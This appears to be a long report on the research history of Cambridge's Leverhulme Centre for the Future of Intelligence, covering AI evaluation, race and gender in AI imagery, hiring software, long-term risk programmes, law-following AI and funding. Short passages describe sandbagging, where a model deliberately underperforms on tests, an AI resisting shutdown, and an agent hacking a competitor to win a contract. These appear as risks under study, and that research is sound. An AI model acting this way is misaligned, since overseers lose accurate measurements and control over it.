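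The project follows naturally from the study of animal minds, because in both cases researchers must infer something hidden from what they can observe. But consciousness is harder to test for than ability. If a machine reliably finds hidden food, it has the ability to do so, whatever method it uses, but this does not show that it experiences anything while it searches. A language model's reports about its own feelings are also weak evidence, because it has learned from huge amounts of text in which people describe theirs. Researchers therefore cannot simply reuse the methods that worked for Animal-AI, and would first need a theory of which processes produce consciousness.

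### Whether this is safety research

Beyret and colleagues hoped that Animal-AI would lead to many innovations in reinforcement learning, and Crosby and colleagues hoped that solving its problems would be a milestone on the way to general intelligence. Safety was not its main focus, and someone who fears very capable machines might reasonably wish that the researchers had not tried to help develop them.

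The later work is more useful for safety. If a hospital can tell in advance that a model will probably get a certain kind of question wrong, it can send those questions to a doctor. A government may also want to predict what a new model could do on tasks nobody has tried yet. But the same measurements can show developers what to improve, so they may speed up AI development as well as make AI safer.

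An ability profile also doesn't measure what a model is inclined to do. A model that is good at understanding other minds might use this ability to comfort people or to deceive them. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by one of the study's secondary authors, argues that researchers could extend the method to inclinations, which would help them test whether models have the right goals and whether safeguards work. This was a plan, and the published scales do not cover inclinations.

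Ability tests also depend on the model trying to do well. If it deliberately answers badly, which researchers call sandbagging, its profile will understate its abilities. That would matter most for the dangerous abilities that safety researchers most want to detect.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British government's AI Security Institute, deals with both problems more directly. The researchers applied a standard method from human testing to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. Three traits explained most of the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. About ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's score on several of the benchmarks, and the method could detect simple kinds of sandbagging.

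One of the four authors, Konstantinos Voudouris, appears to be the researcher who led the 2023 paper on Animal-AI. The method is not CFI's, and it estimates how hard a question is from how the 192 models did on it, whereas the general scales of Zhou and colleagues rate the question itself. But it also infers hidden traits from patterns of behaviour, in this case traits that safety researchers care about.

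## Research on race, gender and colonial history in AI, from 2020

Cave studied what people had used the idea of intelligence to justify. His work became part of Decolonising AI, a project that Kanta Dihal led. Decolonising a subject means looking for assumptions and inequalities left over from colonial rule and trying to remove them.

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence describes the problem as a vicious cycle. Developers come mostly from a few social groups, so they may build systems that suit those groups and not notice when a system fails for other people. The systems also learn from data about an unequal society. If a bank has rarely lent to people in poor districts, for example, a program that learns from its records may turn them down too, and the districts will stay poor. The centre's own example is Google's photo software. It labelled some Black people as gorillas,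 and Google responded by removing the label.

Each half of the cycle needs its own remedy, because a more diverse team would still have the bank's biased records, and even with perfect data a team might still build something that suits only people like themselves. The project aimed to find the most effective remedies, but its two listed papers cover the history of an idea and images of AI, and neither tests a remedy.

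### What people used intelligence for

*The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) began with Plato, who wanted philosophers to rule. Aristotle went further and argued that people who lacked reason were slaves by nature. From the seventeenth century, Europeans used similar arguments to justify conquering other peoples. The word "intelligence" was not common in English until the late nineteenth century, when it spread with eugenics, the movement to control who had children. Carl Brigham, an American psychologist, used army recruits' intelligence test results to rank northern Europeans highest and Black Americans lowest. He later admitted that his analysis was baseless, but by then it had helped bring in stricter immigration laws.

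Cave argued that calling someone intelligent has long implied that they deserve power, and that this may distort how people think about AI. He took no position on whether modern intelligence tests are sound. His best evidence was an American study which found that academic disciplines that prize raw brilliance, including computer science, have fewer women and African Americans. The finding fits his argument, although a correlation cannot show that the emphasis on brilliance keeps them out.

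He also criticised the open letter that followed the Puerto Rico meeting, because it described everything civilisation has to offer as a product of human intelligence. He pointed out that earlier generations would have given as much credit to piety or hard work. Hawking and Russell had made the letter's claim in a 2014 article. As CFI's executive director, he was questioning an assumption behind the centre's own founding, because Hawking had later opened CFI, Russell led its Berkeley spoke, and CSER's founders had signed the letter.

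Cave then argued that if people have learned that the more intelligent are entitled to rule, they will expect intelligent machines to enslave them. This might also explain why, as the researcher Kate Crawford observed, the loudest warnings about superintelligence came from affluent white men. Such men have used their supposed intelligence to justify their position, so they have the most to lose. Cave thought that people who were already oppressed might be less worried.

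This may help to explain why stories about robot uprisings are so popular, but it is not evidence of whether the danger is real. Russell's argument about the off switch requires only a capable machine with a badly chosen goal, without any assumption about who deserves to rule. Affluent white men also had more than their share of senior posts in technology and philosophy, so they might have been the most vocal people on almost any question about AI. A survey could test whether they worry more than others, but Cave did not cite one. He claimed only that the history makes the fear "easier to understand", which is compatible with his earlier view that people should take the argument for an intelligence explosion seriously.

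### Images of AI

Later in 2020, Cave and Dihal, in *The Whiteness of AI*, applied this history to pictures, voices and films. They write "white" for the colour and "White" for the race, and argue that the English-speaking West usually portrays AI as one or both. They had four bodies of evidence:

| Type of AI | Examples | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots | Nao, Pepper, Sophia | Other researchers' observations |
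| Chatbots and voice assistants | ELIZA, Siri | Other scholars' interpretations and anecdotes |
| Stock images | Google results, two book covers | Two searches on one day |
| Film and television | The Terminator, HAL, Ava in *Ex Machina* | Selected examples |

The evidence on robots is less clear than Cave and Dihal suggest. One observation they quote is that nearly all lifelike robots have "Asian or Caucasian" features, which does not mean that nearly all are White. The best-known story about voice assistants comes second-hand from a former Apple employee. When the employee asked why Siri's developers were not working on African American English, a manager replied that Apple's products were for the premium market.

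Cave and Dihal ran the image searches on 13 April 2020, using a browser that hid their location and search history. Most of the top results for "artificial intelligence" were too abstract to have a race, such as brains and circuits. Two showed human hands, both White, and two showed robots, both white in colour. A second search, for "artificial intelligence robot", produced many more white robots. The University of Cambridge's press release said that every result that wasn't abstract was either Caucasian or literally white. This wording is stronger than the paper's, and it combines race with the colour of the robots, which the paper tries to keep apart.

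In "The Whiteness of AI" (2020), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal found that White actors play or voice nearly all the famous AIs in film and television, from the robot in *Metropolis* to Samantha in *Her*. They named *Westworld* and *Humans* as recent exceptions. They did not count AIs in a representative sample, so their examples don't show how common such exceptions are.

### Whether people think robots have a race

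The searches show very little about race if a white robot is just a white object, so Cave and Dihal relied on experiments by other researchers. In *Robots and racism* (2018), Bartneck, Yogeeswaran and colleagues recoloured pictures of the Nao robot to match the skin of Black and White people, then asked participants what race it was. According to Cave and Dihal, between 53% and 70% gave the race that the colouring was meant to suggest, and only 7% to 20% chose "does not apply".

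Many people will assign a race to a robot with human skin tones, at least when a questionnaire asks them to. The experiments did not test ordinary white plastic. In *Robots Can Be More Than Black And White*, Addison, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2019) suggested that future work try true black and white, as well as blue or green. Until someone does this, reading a white-coloured robot as racially White is an interpretation.

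Other experiments tested whether people treat robots differently because of their apparent race. In a video game, participants had to shoot armed figures and spare unarmed ones as quickly as possible. Earlier research with pictures of men had found that people were quicker to shoot armed Black men than armed White men, and slower to spare unarmed Black men. In 2018, Bartneck and colleagues reported a similar bias towards robots. Cave and Dihal cited Addison and colleagues for the same finding, but the sentence they quoted describes the 2018 study. Addison and colleagues' own experiments, from 2019, had more mixed results.

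The table shows how long participants took, on average, to decide not to shoot an unarmed robot, in thousandths of a second.

| Experiment | Black | Brown | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, Nao, first half | 638 | – | 633 |
| First, Nao, second half | 627 | – | 619 |
| Second, InMoov | 600 | 595 | 600 |
| Second, Nao | 612 | 613 | 615 |
| Second, Robosapien | 595 | 583 | 586 |

In the first experiment, 106 people were slightly slower to spare the Black robots, but no quicker to shoot them when they were armed. The second had 312 participants and added brown robots. The bias disappeared overall, although participants were still slower to spare the Black version of one model, Robosapien. Addison and colleagues suspected that adding a third colour had removed the bias, which would mean that more varied robots might reduce prejudice. But they had also changed the robot models and the number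 of rounds, and the overall result was close to the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.07). The effect on behaviour is therefore small and may not be reliable, but the evidence that people assign races to robots is much stronger.

### Three explanations

Cave and Dihal offered three explanations for the images. The simplest is that White designers think of a typical human as White, so they make human-like machines White without noticing. Cave and Dihal thought this was true but incomplete, because the same film industry has often given aliens other races. Ming the Merciless, the villain of *Flash Gordon*, is an East Asian stereotype, and critics have called Jar Jar Binks in *Star Wars* a West Indian one.

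Their second explanation is that people imagine AI as intelligent, professional and powerful, and Western culture has long associated all three qualities with White people. Cave's history of intelligence supports the claim about intelligence. Their third explanation is that AI servants allow people to imagine a life of leisure in which people of colour are not needed even for housework.

The comparison with aliens is the best of these arguments, because the film-makers are roughly the same and only the type of character changes. But a few famous aliens cannot show what most aliens are like. Superman is a White alien, but he is also very powerful, so he fits the second explanation quite well. Researchers could test the comparison properly by recording the race and role of every robot and alien in a random sample of films. The third explanation would be harder to test, because an all-White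 future might simply result from casting only White actors.

Cave and Dihal described their methods as qualitative and said all three explanations needed further investigation. They suggested three possible harms. The images might affect who goes into AI and whom companies hire. People might trust a machine that seems White over a person who is not, though Cave and Dihal acknowledged this was speculation. The images might also "misdirect concern" by focusing debate on what AI could do to White middle-class men.

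Cave and Dihal's example was unemployment, though that phrase alone could be read as dismissing research on catastrophic risk. They thought politicians paid too much attention to professional jobs when AI was more likely to harm people who were already marginalised, for instance through automated decisions about them. AI has since become much better at professional work, so concern about lawyers and programmers now looks more reasonable than it did in 2020. Poorer people may still have more to lose from a bad automated decision and less chance of getting it reversed.

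### The critics

*The White of the AI*, an essay in Quillette, attacked the paper from outside the field. Quillette is an online magazine that often criticises academic work on race and gender, and the essay's author had co-written a book on AI and robotics. The author counted only 39 images in the paper, 35 of them from the two searches. The 18 pictures of robots showed fewer than ten different robots, several from more than one angle. The author also argued that plastic is often white, and that a white robot suggests race little more than a white fridge does.

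The point about the fridge is good. A robot with a face is more like a person than a fridge is, but the experiments with skin tones cannot show how much difference that makes. The small number of robots also matters, because 18 copies of a few popular pictures are weak evidence about what designers imagine. They are better evidence about what the public sees, since someone who searches for a picture will keep seeing the same few robots.

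Other parts of the essay are weaker. The author accused Cave and Dihal of leaving out Pepper and the non-White robots of *Westworld*, but they had discussed Pepper and named *Westworld* as an exception. The author also mentioned lifelike Japanese robots, but Cave and Dihal's claim was about the English-speaking West. The essay's last example, the many AI workers in India and China, doesn't affect the argument about images, but it matters for the project's claim of a vicious cycle. If many developers are Indian or Chinese, the field is short of particular groups, such as women and Black people, rather than of everyone who isn't White.

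Shelley Park, a philosopher, was much more sympathetic in *More than Skin Deep* (2021). She agreed that the images were a problem but thought Cave and Dihal had paid too little attention to gender. Of the 18 robots in the second search, 14 looked like men, mostly deep in thought. The products that companies sell, such as Alexa, more often sound like helpful women. Designers may therefore be making ideal secretaries and daughters rather than copies of themselves.

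Park also noted that many White machines are not especially intelligent. Some are childlike, and others are old and forgetful. This counts against the second explanation, that people make AI White because they imagine it as clever and powerful. She doubted that more varied casting would help much. She thought, for example, that having a Black actor voice Darth Vader reinforced the association between darkness and evil.

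In *Race and AI* (2021), Cave and Dihal replied that Western culture portrays White people in every kind of role, including fools and villains, but limits everyone else to a few stereotypes. In the film *Ex Machina*, their example, the White android Ava is eloquent and outwits a man to escape. The East Asian android Kyoko cannot speak and serves the inventor, and a Black android appears without a head.

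This reply makes the theory more plausible but harder to disprove, since a clever White robot and a stupid one now both fit it. The theory still predicts that non-White machines should have a much narrower range of roles. Cave and Dihal mentioned two characters that do not fit the stereotypes, Maeve in *Westworld* and the android soldier in *Outside the Wire*, and recommended more like them. A count could also settle whether these are rare exceptions or a trend.

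Disagreement remained over whether the Terminator looks ideally White, and the film fits both readings. Park thought Arnold Schwarzenegger's muscles made the character look like a savage, and so not ideally White. Cave and Dihal thought a carefully trained body represented the victory of mind over matter, which Western culture has claimed as a White achievement.

The exchange also raised the practical question of how designers should handle race in robots. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, who had helped run the 2018 robot experiments, had described a dilemma in *Robotics has a race problem*. If designers make all robots White, they leave everyone else out, but if they give a robot servant dark skin, they echo the history of slavery. Sparrow favoured robots that do not look human. Cave and Dihal saw a drawback, because people often trust human-like machines more. In one study, people felt closer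 to a chatbot that shared their race, and the effect was especially strong for Black participants.

### Gender and hiring software

The centre's research on gender and AI began around the same time, and its best-known study is about a product that companies were already using. An applicant for a job records answers to interview questions, and software rates the applicant's personality from the video or a transcript. The companies that sell such software have promised to remove human bias from hiring. Drage and Mackereth (2022), in *Does AI Debias Recruitment?*, argued that this promise is misleading. (Kerry Mackereth now publishes as Kerry McInerney.)

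They studied the marketing of three companies: HireVue, Retorio and myInterview. The first two had nearly 600 web pages each and the third had 97. Drage and Mackereth searched these and the companies' reports for "bias", "diversity", "race" and "gender", and analysed what the companies said about them. They made four arguments:

- Race and gender are not details that a company can delete from a file, because they affect a person's whole life and how other people judge them.
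- A company that buys software to increase diversity may neglect the reasons why women and minorities leave.
- Reading character from faces has a racist history, and people do not all express the same trait in the same way.
- The software helps to create the "ideal candidate" that it claims to find.

Amazon's experience illustrates the first argument. In 2018 it abandoned a recruitment program that had found indirect signs of gender in people's CVs and used them against women. Deleting the applicant's sex is not enough if the program can infer it from other details. But Retorio said that it also compared the average scores of different groups and would correct any significant differences. Drage and Mackereth criticised the company's language and its idea of race, but an independent check of the scores would have been a better test of whether the correction worked.

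The researchers acknowledged that they had not examined the software itself, most of which is secret. Instead, Cambridge computer science students built a demonstration. Cosmos' *AI recruitment tools are “automated pseudoscience” says Cambridge researchers* reported that changing a person's expression, clothes, lighting or background could produce a very different personality assessment. One of the students, quoted in AIhub's *Studying AI recruitment tools* (2022), called it a "toy version" of the models they believed companies used. The demonstration shows how such software can go wrong, but not how often the commercial products do. However, journalists had found similar faults in two commercial products. Clothing affected Retorio's results, and the language of the interview affected myInterview's.

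Economists later tested a commercial hiring tool on real applicants, and the software did better than Drage and Mackereth might have expected. For *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised three technology jobs in the United States and received 3,296 applications. Professional recruiters and an AI tool separately assessed the completed interviews. The tool gave women and under-represented minorities higher scores than the recruiters did, and its shortlists had over 10 percentage points more women and over 7 points more minority candidates. Its scores were also at least twice as good at predicting how applicants' careers would go over the next year.

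But many applicants would not record an interview for software to assess. About 85 in 100 continued if they did not need an interview, 68 if they had to speak to a person online, and only 40 if they had to record their answers alone. Women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview. A company could therefore get fairer scores and still lose many good candidates, including a disproportionate number of women, before the software assessed them.

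The tool in this experiment may work differently from the ones that Drage and Mackereth criticised, and other kinds of AI have produced other results. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment with about 361,000 invented CVs in which leading AI models favoured women but put Black men at a disadvantage. The claims that AI removes bias from hiring and that it cannot make hiring fairer are both still too general. Drage and Mackereth did not make the second claim. They accepted that these tools might help companies recruit a more diverse workforce, but warned that a company can hire more women without treating them any better. That warning applies even to a tool that scores people fairly.

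The University of Cambridge's *Articles about 'Kerry McInerney'* summarises another study on gender, published in 2023, which covered a century of cinema. Only 8% of the AI professionals on screen were women, and half of those women were subordinate to men. *The Whiteness of AI* lacked a count of this kind, although the count cannot show whether the films discouraged women from working in AI.

### From criticism to practical advice

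The centre's later work in this area is more practical. Drage is a co-investigator on Desirable Digitalisation, a collaboration with the University of Bonn whose researchers study what kinds of AI people should want, as well as which they should avoid. They use anthropology and "intersectional" analysis, which considers how race, gender and other categories combine. For example, a Black woman may face problems with a system that neither Black men nor White women face.

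Eleanor Drage, of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, says she also leads a project to help companies comply with the European Union's AI Act. The project follows directly from the study of recruitment, because the Act's drafters classed hiring software as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must produce a lot of documentation, including plans for managing risks and data, and small companies may not have lawyers to prepare it. The project is building free software that takes companies through the requirements step by step and draws on feminist ideas about fairness. To find out whether the software makes systems fairer or only improves the paperwork, researchers would have to compare companies' products before and after they use it.

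Another project, Global Politics of AI, studies how AI affects relations between countries and connects this research with the centre's work on risk. McInerney chairs it with Haydn Belfield, and it belongs to both "AI: Narratives and Justice" and "AI: Futures and Responsibility". Researchers interested in colonial history and those interested in catastrophic risk both have reasons to study these relations, since a few governments and companies control the most powerful systems.

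Rachel Adams, now the centre's executive director, works on the same imbalance of power. In *The New Empire of AI: The Future of Global Inequality*, she describes AI as a new form of empire that could widen the gap between rich and poor countries. This argument differs from the one about images, because a film studio could make all its robots Black without changing who owns the data centres or who does the low-paid work behind them. Cave and Dihal had made a similar point in their reply to Park, calling more diverse images "only scratching the surface" and praising *Sleep Dealer*, a film in which Mexican workers operate robots in the United States from across the border.

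Whether AI will widen that gap depends partly on economics. Rich countries have most of the money and computing power, but cheap AI could also be worth more in a country with few doctors than in one with many. Much also depends on who sets the terms on which poorer countries get the technology. Adams has worked on this directly, co-leading the drafting of the African Union's AI strategy, according to Globethics' *Rachel Adams*.

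## Work on long-term AI risk since 2019

CFI's research on long-term AI risk continued in AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR), the joint programme with CSER that Ó hÉigeartaigh directs. Its stated aim is to shape the long-term impacts of AI "in ways that are safe and beneficial ...". That is close to what Ó hÉigeartaigh promised for the whole of CFI in 2015, but it is now the aim of one of CFI's five programmes.

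The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) share researchers as well as a programme. CFI's *Safety, security and risk* lists six researchers and marks two, Shahar Avin and John Burden, as CSER's, although Burden also has a post at CFI. The same strand includes a CSER project, with funding from the Future of Life Institute, on the dangers of different approaches to general AI. Counting only CFI's own papers would therefore miss some of the programme's work.

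Much of the early work was about dangers that did not depend on superintelligence. In 2019 Avin and Sonja Amadae, who now directs CSER, wrote about machine learning and nuclear weapons. Aviv Ovadya and CFI's Jess Whittlestone considered how to publish research on synthetic media, such as realistic fake videos, without helping people misuse it. According to AI:FAR's *Research themes*, members of the programme also contributed to a 2020 report on AI developers' claims, such as that a system is safe, which outsiders usually cannot check. The report outlined technical and institutional ways to make these claims verifiable.

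The programme's researchers also advised the British Parliament, the European Commission and the United Nations. One of their proposals on international AI governance was among six, out of 108 submitted, to be presented at a UN meeting in 2019. This suggests interest in the proposal but does not show that it influenced what governments later did. AI:FAR now describes its work as "heavily focused" on powerful general-purpose AI and the organisations that develop it.

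### Early warnings of advanced AI

Carla Zoe Cremer and Whittlestone asked what people should watch for if very capable AI might arrive with little notice. Their first paper on this, *Canaries in Technology Mines*, won the best paper award at a 2020 workshop on measuring AI progress. They developed it into *Artificial Canaries* (2021). Both titles refer to the canaries that miners used to detect poisonous gas.

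In their method, experts first name the milestones between today's AI and some important outcome. They then draw a map together, with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first would make the second more likely. The "canaries" are the milestones with many arrows leading out of them, because reaching one could make several others more likely.

Suppose the experts draw arrows from better long-term memory to planning, learning from few examples and managing a long project, but only one from better image recognition, to driving. A regulator who has time to follow only one of the two should follow memory, even if image recognition gets more headlines.

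Cremer and Whittlestone tried the method on progress towards high-level machine intelligence and on harm from language models. They hoped that early warnings would give the public time to influence regulation. But the maps do not show when anything will happen, and their accuracy depends on how well the experts understand the route. If most progress comes from making existing systems larger and training them for longer, developers may reach several milestones at almost the same time, which would leave little warning.

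### Acting out an AI race

The programme has also used role-play to study an AI race. AI:FAR's *Futures and foresight* describes Intelligence Rising, a game about the social and geopolitical impacts of AI. Players run governments and AI companies, choose what to develop and respond to one another's moves.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes patterns that recurred across 43 games over four years, based on the experience of the people who ran them. Races tended to make the simulated world less stable, and cooperation between countries was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them robust. Cybersecurity was also very important, because a lead in AI is worth little if a rival can steal the system.

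Forty-three games are a lot for an exercise like this, but the results depend partly on the rules the designers chose. If neglecting safety makes a disaster more likely in the game, races will tend to end badly there, whether or not they do in reality. The findings are better evidence of how people reason under competitive pressure than of what will happen between the United States and China. The game could still test Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's earlier claim that talk of a race is itself dangerous. Half the groups could read a briefing that describes AI development as a race, and the other half could read one with the same facts but no mention of racing.

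### The case against two camps

By 2018, people who studied the effects of AI often seemed to fall into two camps, which Baum (2018) called "presentists" and "futurists" in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*. He thought it more useful to distinguish people who develop AI for intellectual reasons from people who want it to benefit society, which would put many presentists and futurists on the same side.

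Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that it was a mistake to separate the two kinds of concern. They thought people worried about superhuman AI should care about present problems because today's policies, collaborations and research directions could affect what happens much later. For example, a law that lets inspectors examine hiring software might give them the powers and experience to examine far more capable systems. People worried about privacy or bias could also use the forecasts and contingency plans of those worried about superhuman AI.

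This shows that each camp has reasons to read the other's work, but not that the same work serves both equally well. If inspecting hiring software helps only slightly with superhuman AI, someone who thinks extinction is likely should probably still work on preventing extinction.

Carina Prunkl at FHI and Whittlestone at CFI took the argument further in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*. They found that people used the two labels for at least four different things:

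- capabilities, or whether the AI exists now or would be much more advanced
- impacts, or whether the effects come soon or far in the future
- certainty, or how well anyone understands those effects
- extremity, or whether to study effects of every size or mainly the largest

All four are matters of degree. The first two are about time, while Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the other two were better understood as motives for choosing a subject.

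Mixing them up causes misunderstandings. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni used a survey to argue that superhuman AI was no threat, because experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never assumed it was coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the actual disagreement between Etzioni and Bostrom was about whether work on the problem was important and practical now.

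### One loan program on four scales

The bank program that turns down people from poor districts shows what the four dimensions add. The table compares two of the program's effects with the danger that Russell's group studied at Berkeley.

| Dimension | The program refuses a loan | Refusals keep districts poor for decades | A very capable AI resists shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Current | Current | Much more advanced |
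| Impacts | Immediate | Long-term | Long-term |
| Certainty | Fairly high | Lower | Low |
| Extremity | One household | Many communities | Possibly everyone |

Most people would call the first column near-term and the last long-term. The middle column fits neither label, because the software is ordinary but its effects reach the next generation. A family that cannot buy a house has less to leave to its children, and a district without loans has fewer businesses to employ them.

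The scale of the harm also depends on how many banks use the same program. Suppose ten banks each have a 20% chance of wrongly refusing a particular applicant. If their mistakes are independent, all ten will refuse that person about once in ten million cases. If all ten buy the same program, this will happen one time in five, even though each bank's error rate is unchanged.

Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that researchers were neglecting questions like this one. They described their own work as mostly about the medium- and long-term impacts of near- and medium-term AI, and CFI's work as a whole as covering a wide range of capabilities and impacts. On their account, research on present-day discrimination can be long-term research if it studies the later effects, but not if it only counts this month's unfair refusals.

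### Whether the priorities conflict

People in both camps have argued that there is a real choice to make between near-term and long-term concerns. Prunkl and Whittlestone quoted Kate Crawford as calling fears about existential risk "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared such fears to worrying about overpopulation on Mars before anyone has set foot there. On the other side, Bostrom and Tegmark suggested that the dangers of superintelligence far outweigh any near-term concern.

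AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) makes a more recent and milder version of the complaint. It says that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously, but objects to the "outsized attention" that superintelligence and AGI receive when highly capable models already need governing. Pointing out connections between the two subjects does not answer this objection, which is about how people divide their attention, because a centre with money for one post still has to choose between an expert on discrimination and an expert on loss of control.

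Policies can also conflict. Whittlestone and Ovadya had written about a tension between openness and prudence in AI research. If a developer publishes a model, outsiders can check it for bias, but criminals can also adapt it. Keeping it secret makes misuse harder but leaves more power with the company.

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, who both had links with CFI, proposed a way for people with different concerns about AI to cooperate in *Bridging the gap*. They borrowed the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same practical measure for different reasons. One group might want independent audits of AI companies because of bias, and another because of dangerous capabilities. Both could vote for a law requiring audits, even if they later disagreed about what the auditors should look for.

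Another proposal was to look 5 to 15 years ahead. The Trust & Technology Initiative's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* based this on the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people can steer a new technology most easily before they know what it will do, but by the time they know, it may be too late to change it. Impacts 5 to 15 years away might be in a "sweet spot", close enough to predict and far enough off to influence. AI:FAR listed a project on these mid-term impacts, meaning those of AI that falls short of human-level intelligence.

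But where the sweet spot lies depends on how fast AI improves. AI:FAR now reports that models are rapidly reaching the limits of the standard tests and can work more independently and for longer. Some research that looked long-term in 2019 is therefore about products that companies sell today. The disagreement over capabilities has narrowed, but the moral disagreement has not narrowed in the same way. Someone who accepts every forecast about superhuman AI may still choose to work on discrimination because they believe that the worst-off people should come first.

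### Departures and the end of the Oxford partnership

Several of the people who made these arguments left. Whittlestone, whose post at CFI ended in 2021, went on to lead AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. Stix worked for OpenAI and later Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Maas joined the Institute for Law & AI, another think tank, but is still an associate fellow at CFI. Snyder-Beattie, who had led the horizon-scanning project, had already gone to Open Philanthropy.

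These moves hurt CFI but not necessarily the field, since they took people closer to the decisions they had been studying. Whittlestone co-wrote four of the nine papers that AI:FAR lists on foresight, all four from 2021 and 2022. Of the three later papers on the list, one is about the role-playing game and two are about measuring and predicting what AI systems can do. The programme's foresight research seems to have moved towards the evaluation work that Hernández-Orallo and Burden were already doing.

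FHI, CFI's partner in Oxford, closed on 16 April 2024. By FHI's account, Oxford's philosophy faculty had not let it hire or raise money since 2020. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. The partnership, which produced the papers on value alignment and brought Prunkl and Whittlestone together, probably weakened gradually between 2020 and the closure.

By July 2024 the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) listed only two spokes, Berkeley and Imperial. It is unclear exactly when the Oxford spoke ended. In August 2026 another Cambridge website still carried Price's early description of the centre, which included the Oxford Martin School as a partner, but this is more likely to be old text than evidence that the partnership survived. CFI lost a group that had specialised in catastrophic risk since 2005, for reasons that had little to do with CFI's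 own choices.

### Law-following AI

The centre has since found a new partner for research on advanced AI, the Institute for Law & AI. Christoph Winter, CFI's assistant professor of law and AI, is also the institute's founding director, according to Hack the Law's *Law-Following AI*. In August 2025 the institute held a workshop in Cambridge for more than forty scholars, with support from CFI and a British government research agency. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) reported on it in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*.

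The version published in Lawfare defines a law-following AI as an agent that refuses to follow illegal orders or use illegal means. If a builder tells an agent to win a contract by bribing an official, the order is illegal. If the builder tells it only to win the contract and the agent decides to break into a competitor's computers, the means are illegal. The second case is the problem Russell described, in which a system ignores whatever its objective leaves out. The law supplies many of the missing limits, and because it is written down, an agent does not have to work them out by watching people.

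CFI and the Institute for Law & AI hosted a second workshop at Jesus College, Cambridge, from 10 to 12 June 2026. They planned for about 100 people. The institute's *Workshop on Law-Following AI 2026* listed questions that anyone building a law-following AI agent would first have to answer, including which laws it should follow, how strictly, and how it should judge whether an action is likely to be illegal.

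It is hard to decide how strictly an agent should avoid breaking the law. If an agent makes 1,000 decisions a day, each with a 2% chance of breaking some law, and refuses whenever the chance is above 1%, it will do nothing at all. If it refuses only above 50%, it will break the law about 20 times a day. A sensible rule would also set a lower threshold for serious offences, such as poisoning a river, than for minor ones, such as parking badly.

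Another difficulty is that many crimes depend on what a person intended, and it is not obvious what a program intends. Laws also have gaps, especially for things that nobody could do until recently, and a bad government could pass laws that turn obedient agents against its citizens. Law-following would therefore not solve value alignment, but a country could require it without first agreeing on what people value. It also suits both camps, because an agent that commits fraud is a problem today, and a far more capable one that ignored the law could do much worse.

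### The programme in 2026

AI:FAR is still active. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was still its director in August 2026, according to *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP). He works with Chinese researchers on AI governance and co-chairs the governance programme of the World AI Conference. The risk research also has official recognition. On 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), the Commission appointed 60 experts for two years to help it apply the AI Act, mainly to general-purpose models. The Institute for Technology and Humanity counted five current or former CFI members among them, including current academics Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and Hernández-Orallo, and former member Stix.

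The programme's size is harder to establish. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence lists 14 people on its page for AI:FAR, but they include Whittlestone, who left in 2021, and two associate fellows. Several others, such as Drage and McInerney, are better known for research on gender and race and may be listed because of the shared project on global politics.

In May 2026 the Institute for Technology and Humanity listed 27 academic staff, 20 of them at CFI. Only six of AI:FAR's 14 people were on the list. It was incomplete, since it omitted Hernández-Orallo, so people missing from it have not necessarily left. Of the 20 CFI academics listed, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Pacchiardi, Winter and perhaps one or two others had a clear connection to the risks or governance of very capable AI. Avin was listed under CSER. The programme probably has a core of about half a dozen people across the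 two centres, with a wider group who contribute to particular projects.

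## How fixed-term money, teaching and a new institute shaped the centre

CFI could keep its researchers, in risk or any other subject, only while it had funding for them. The Leverhulme Trust gives its research centres up to £1 million a year for five to ten years, according to C2D3's notice about a later round. CFI received the maximum, £10 million over ten years.

CFI had a fixed grant of £10 million to spend over ten years. The Leverhulme Trust funds itself from investments, which were worth about £3.9 billion at the end of 2021. It planned to withdraw 3% of their value each year, according to its *Trustees' Annual Report and Financial Statements 2021*. If Cambridge could have invested CFI's grant on the same terms, the centre would have had about £300,000 a year indefinitely. Instead, it had about £1 million a year for ten years, after which it would need other funding.

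### What the grant left out

The Trust's grants pay for researchers but contribute little towards the time of academics with permanent posts. The University of Glasgow's *Leverhulme Research Centres Briefing* (2026), written for staff planning bids, sets out the likely terms based on earlier rounds. A centre's leaders can ask for money to cover replacement teaching, up to a third of a full-time post, for three years. The grant pays nothing for the time of other permanent academics who take part.

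A director who spends a third of the working week on a centre for ten years does about 3.3 years of full-time work. The grant covers only one of those years, and the university pays for the rest. Glasgow also suggested that a university should offer about one free studentship for every £1 million, or ten for a centre of CFI's size, and told its own schools to expect a loss on the budget.

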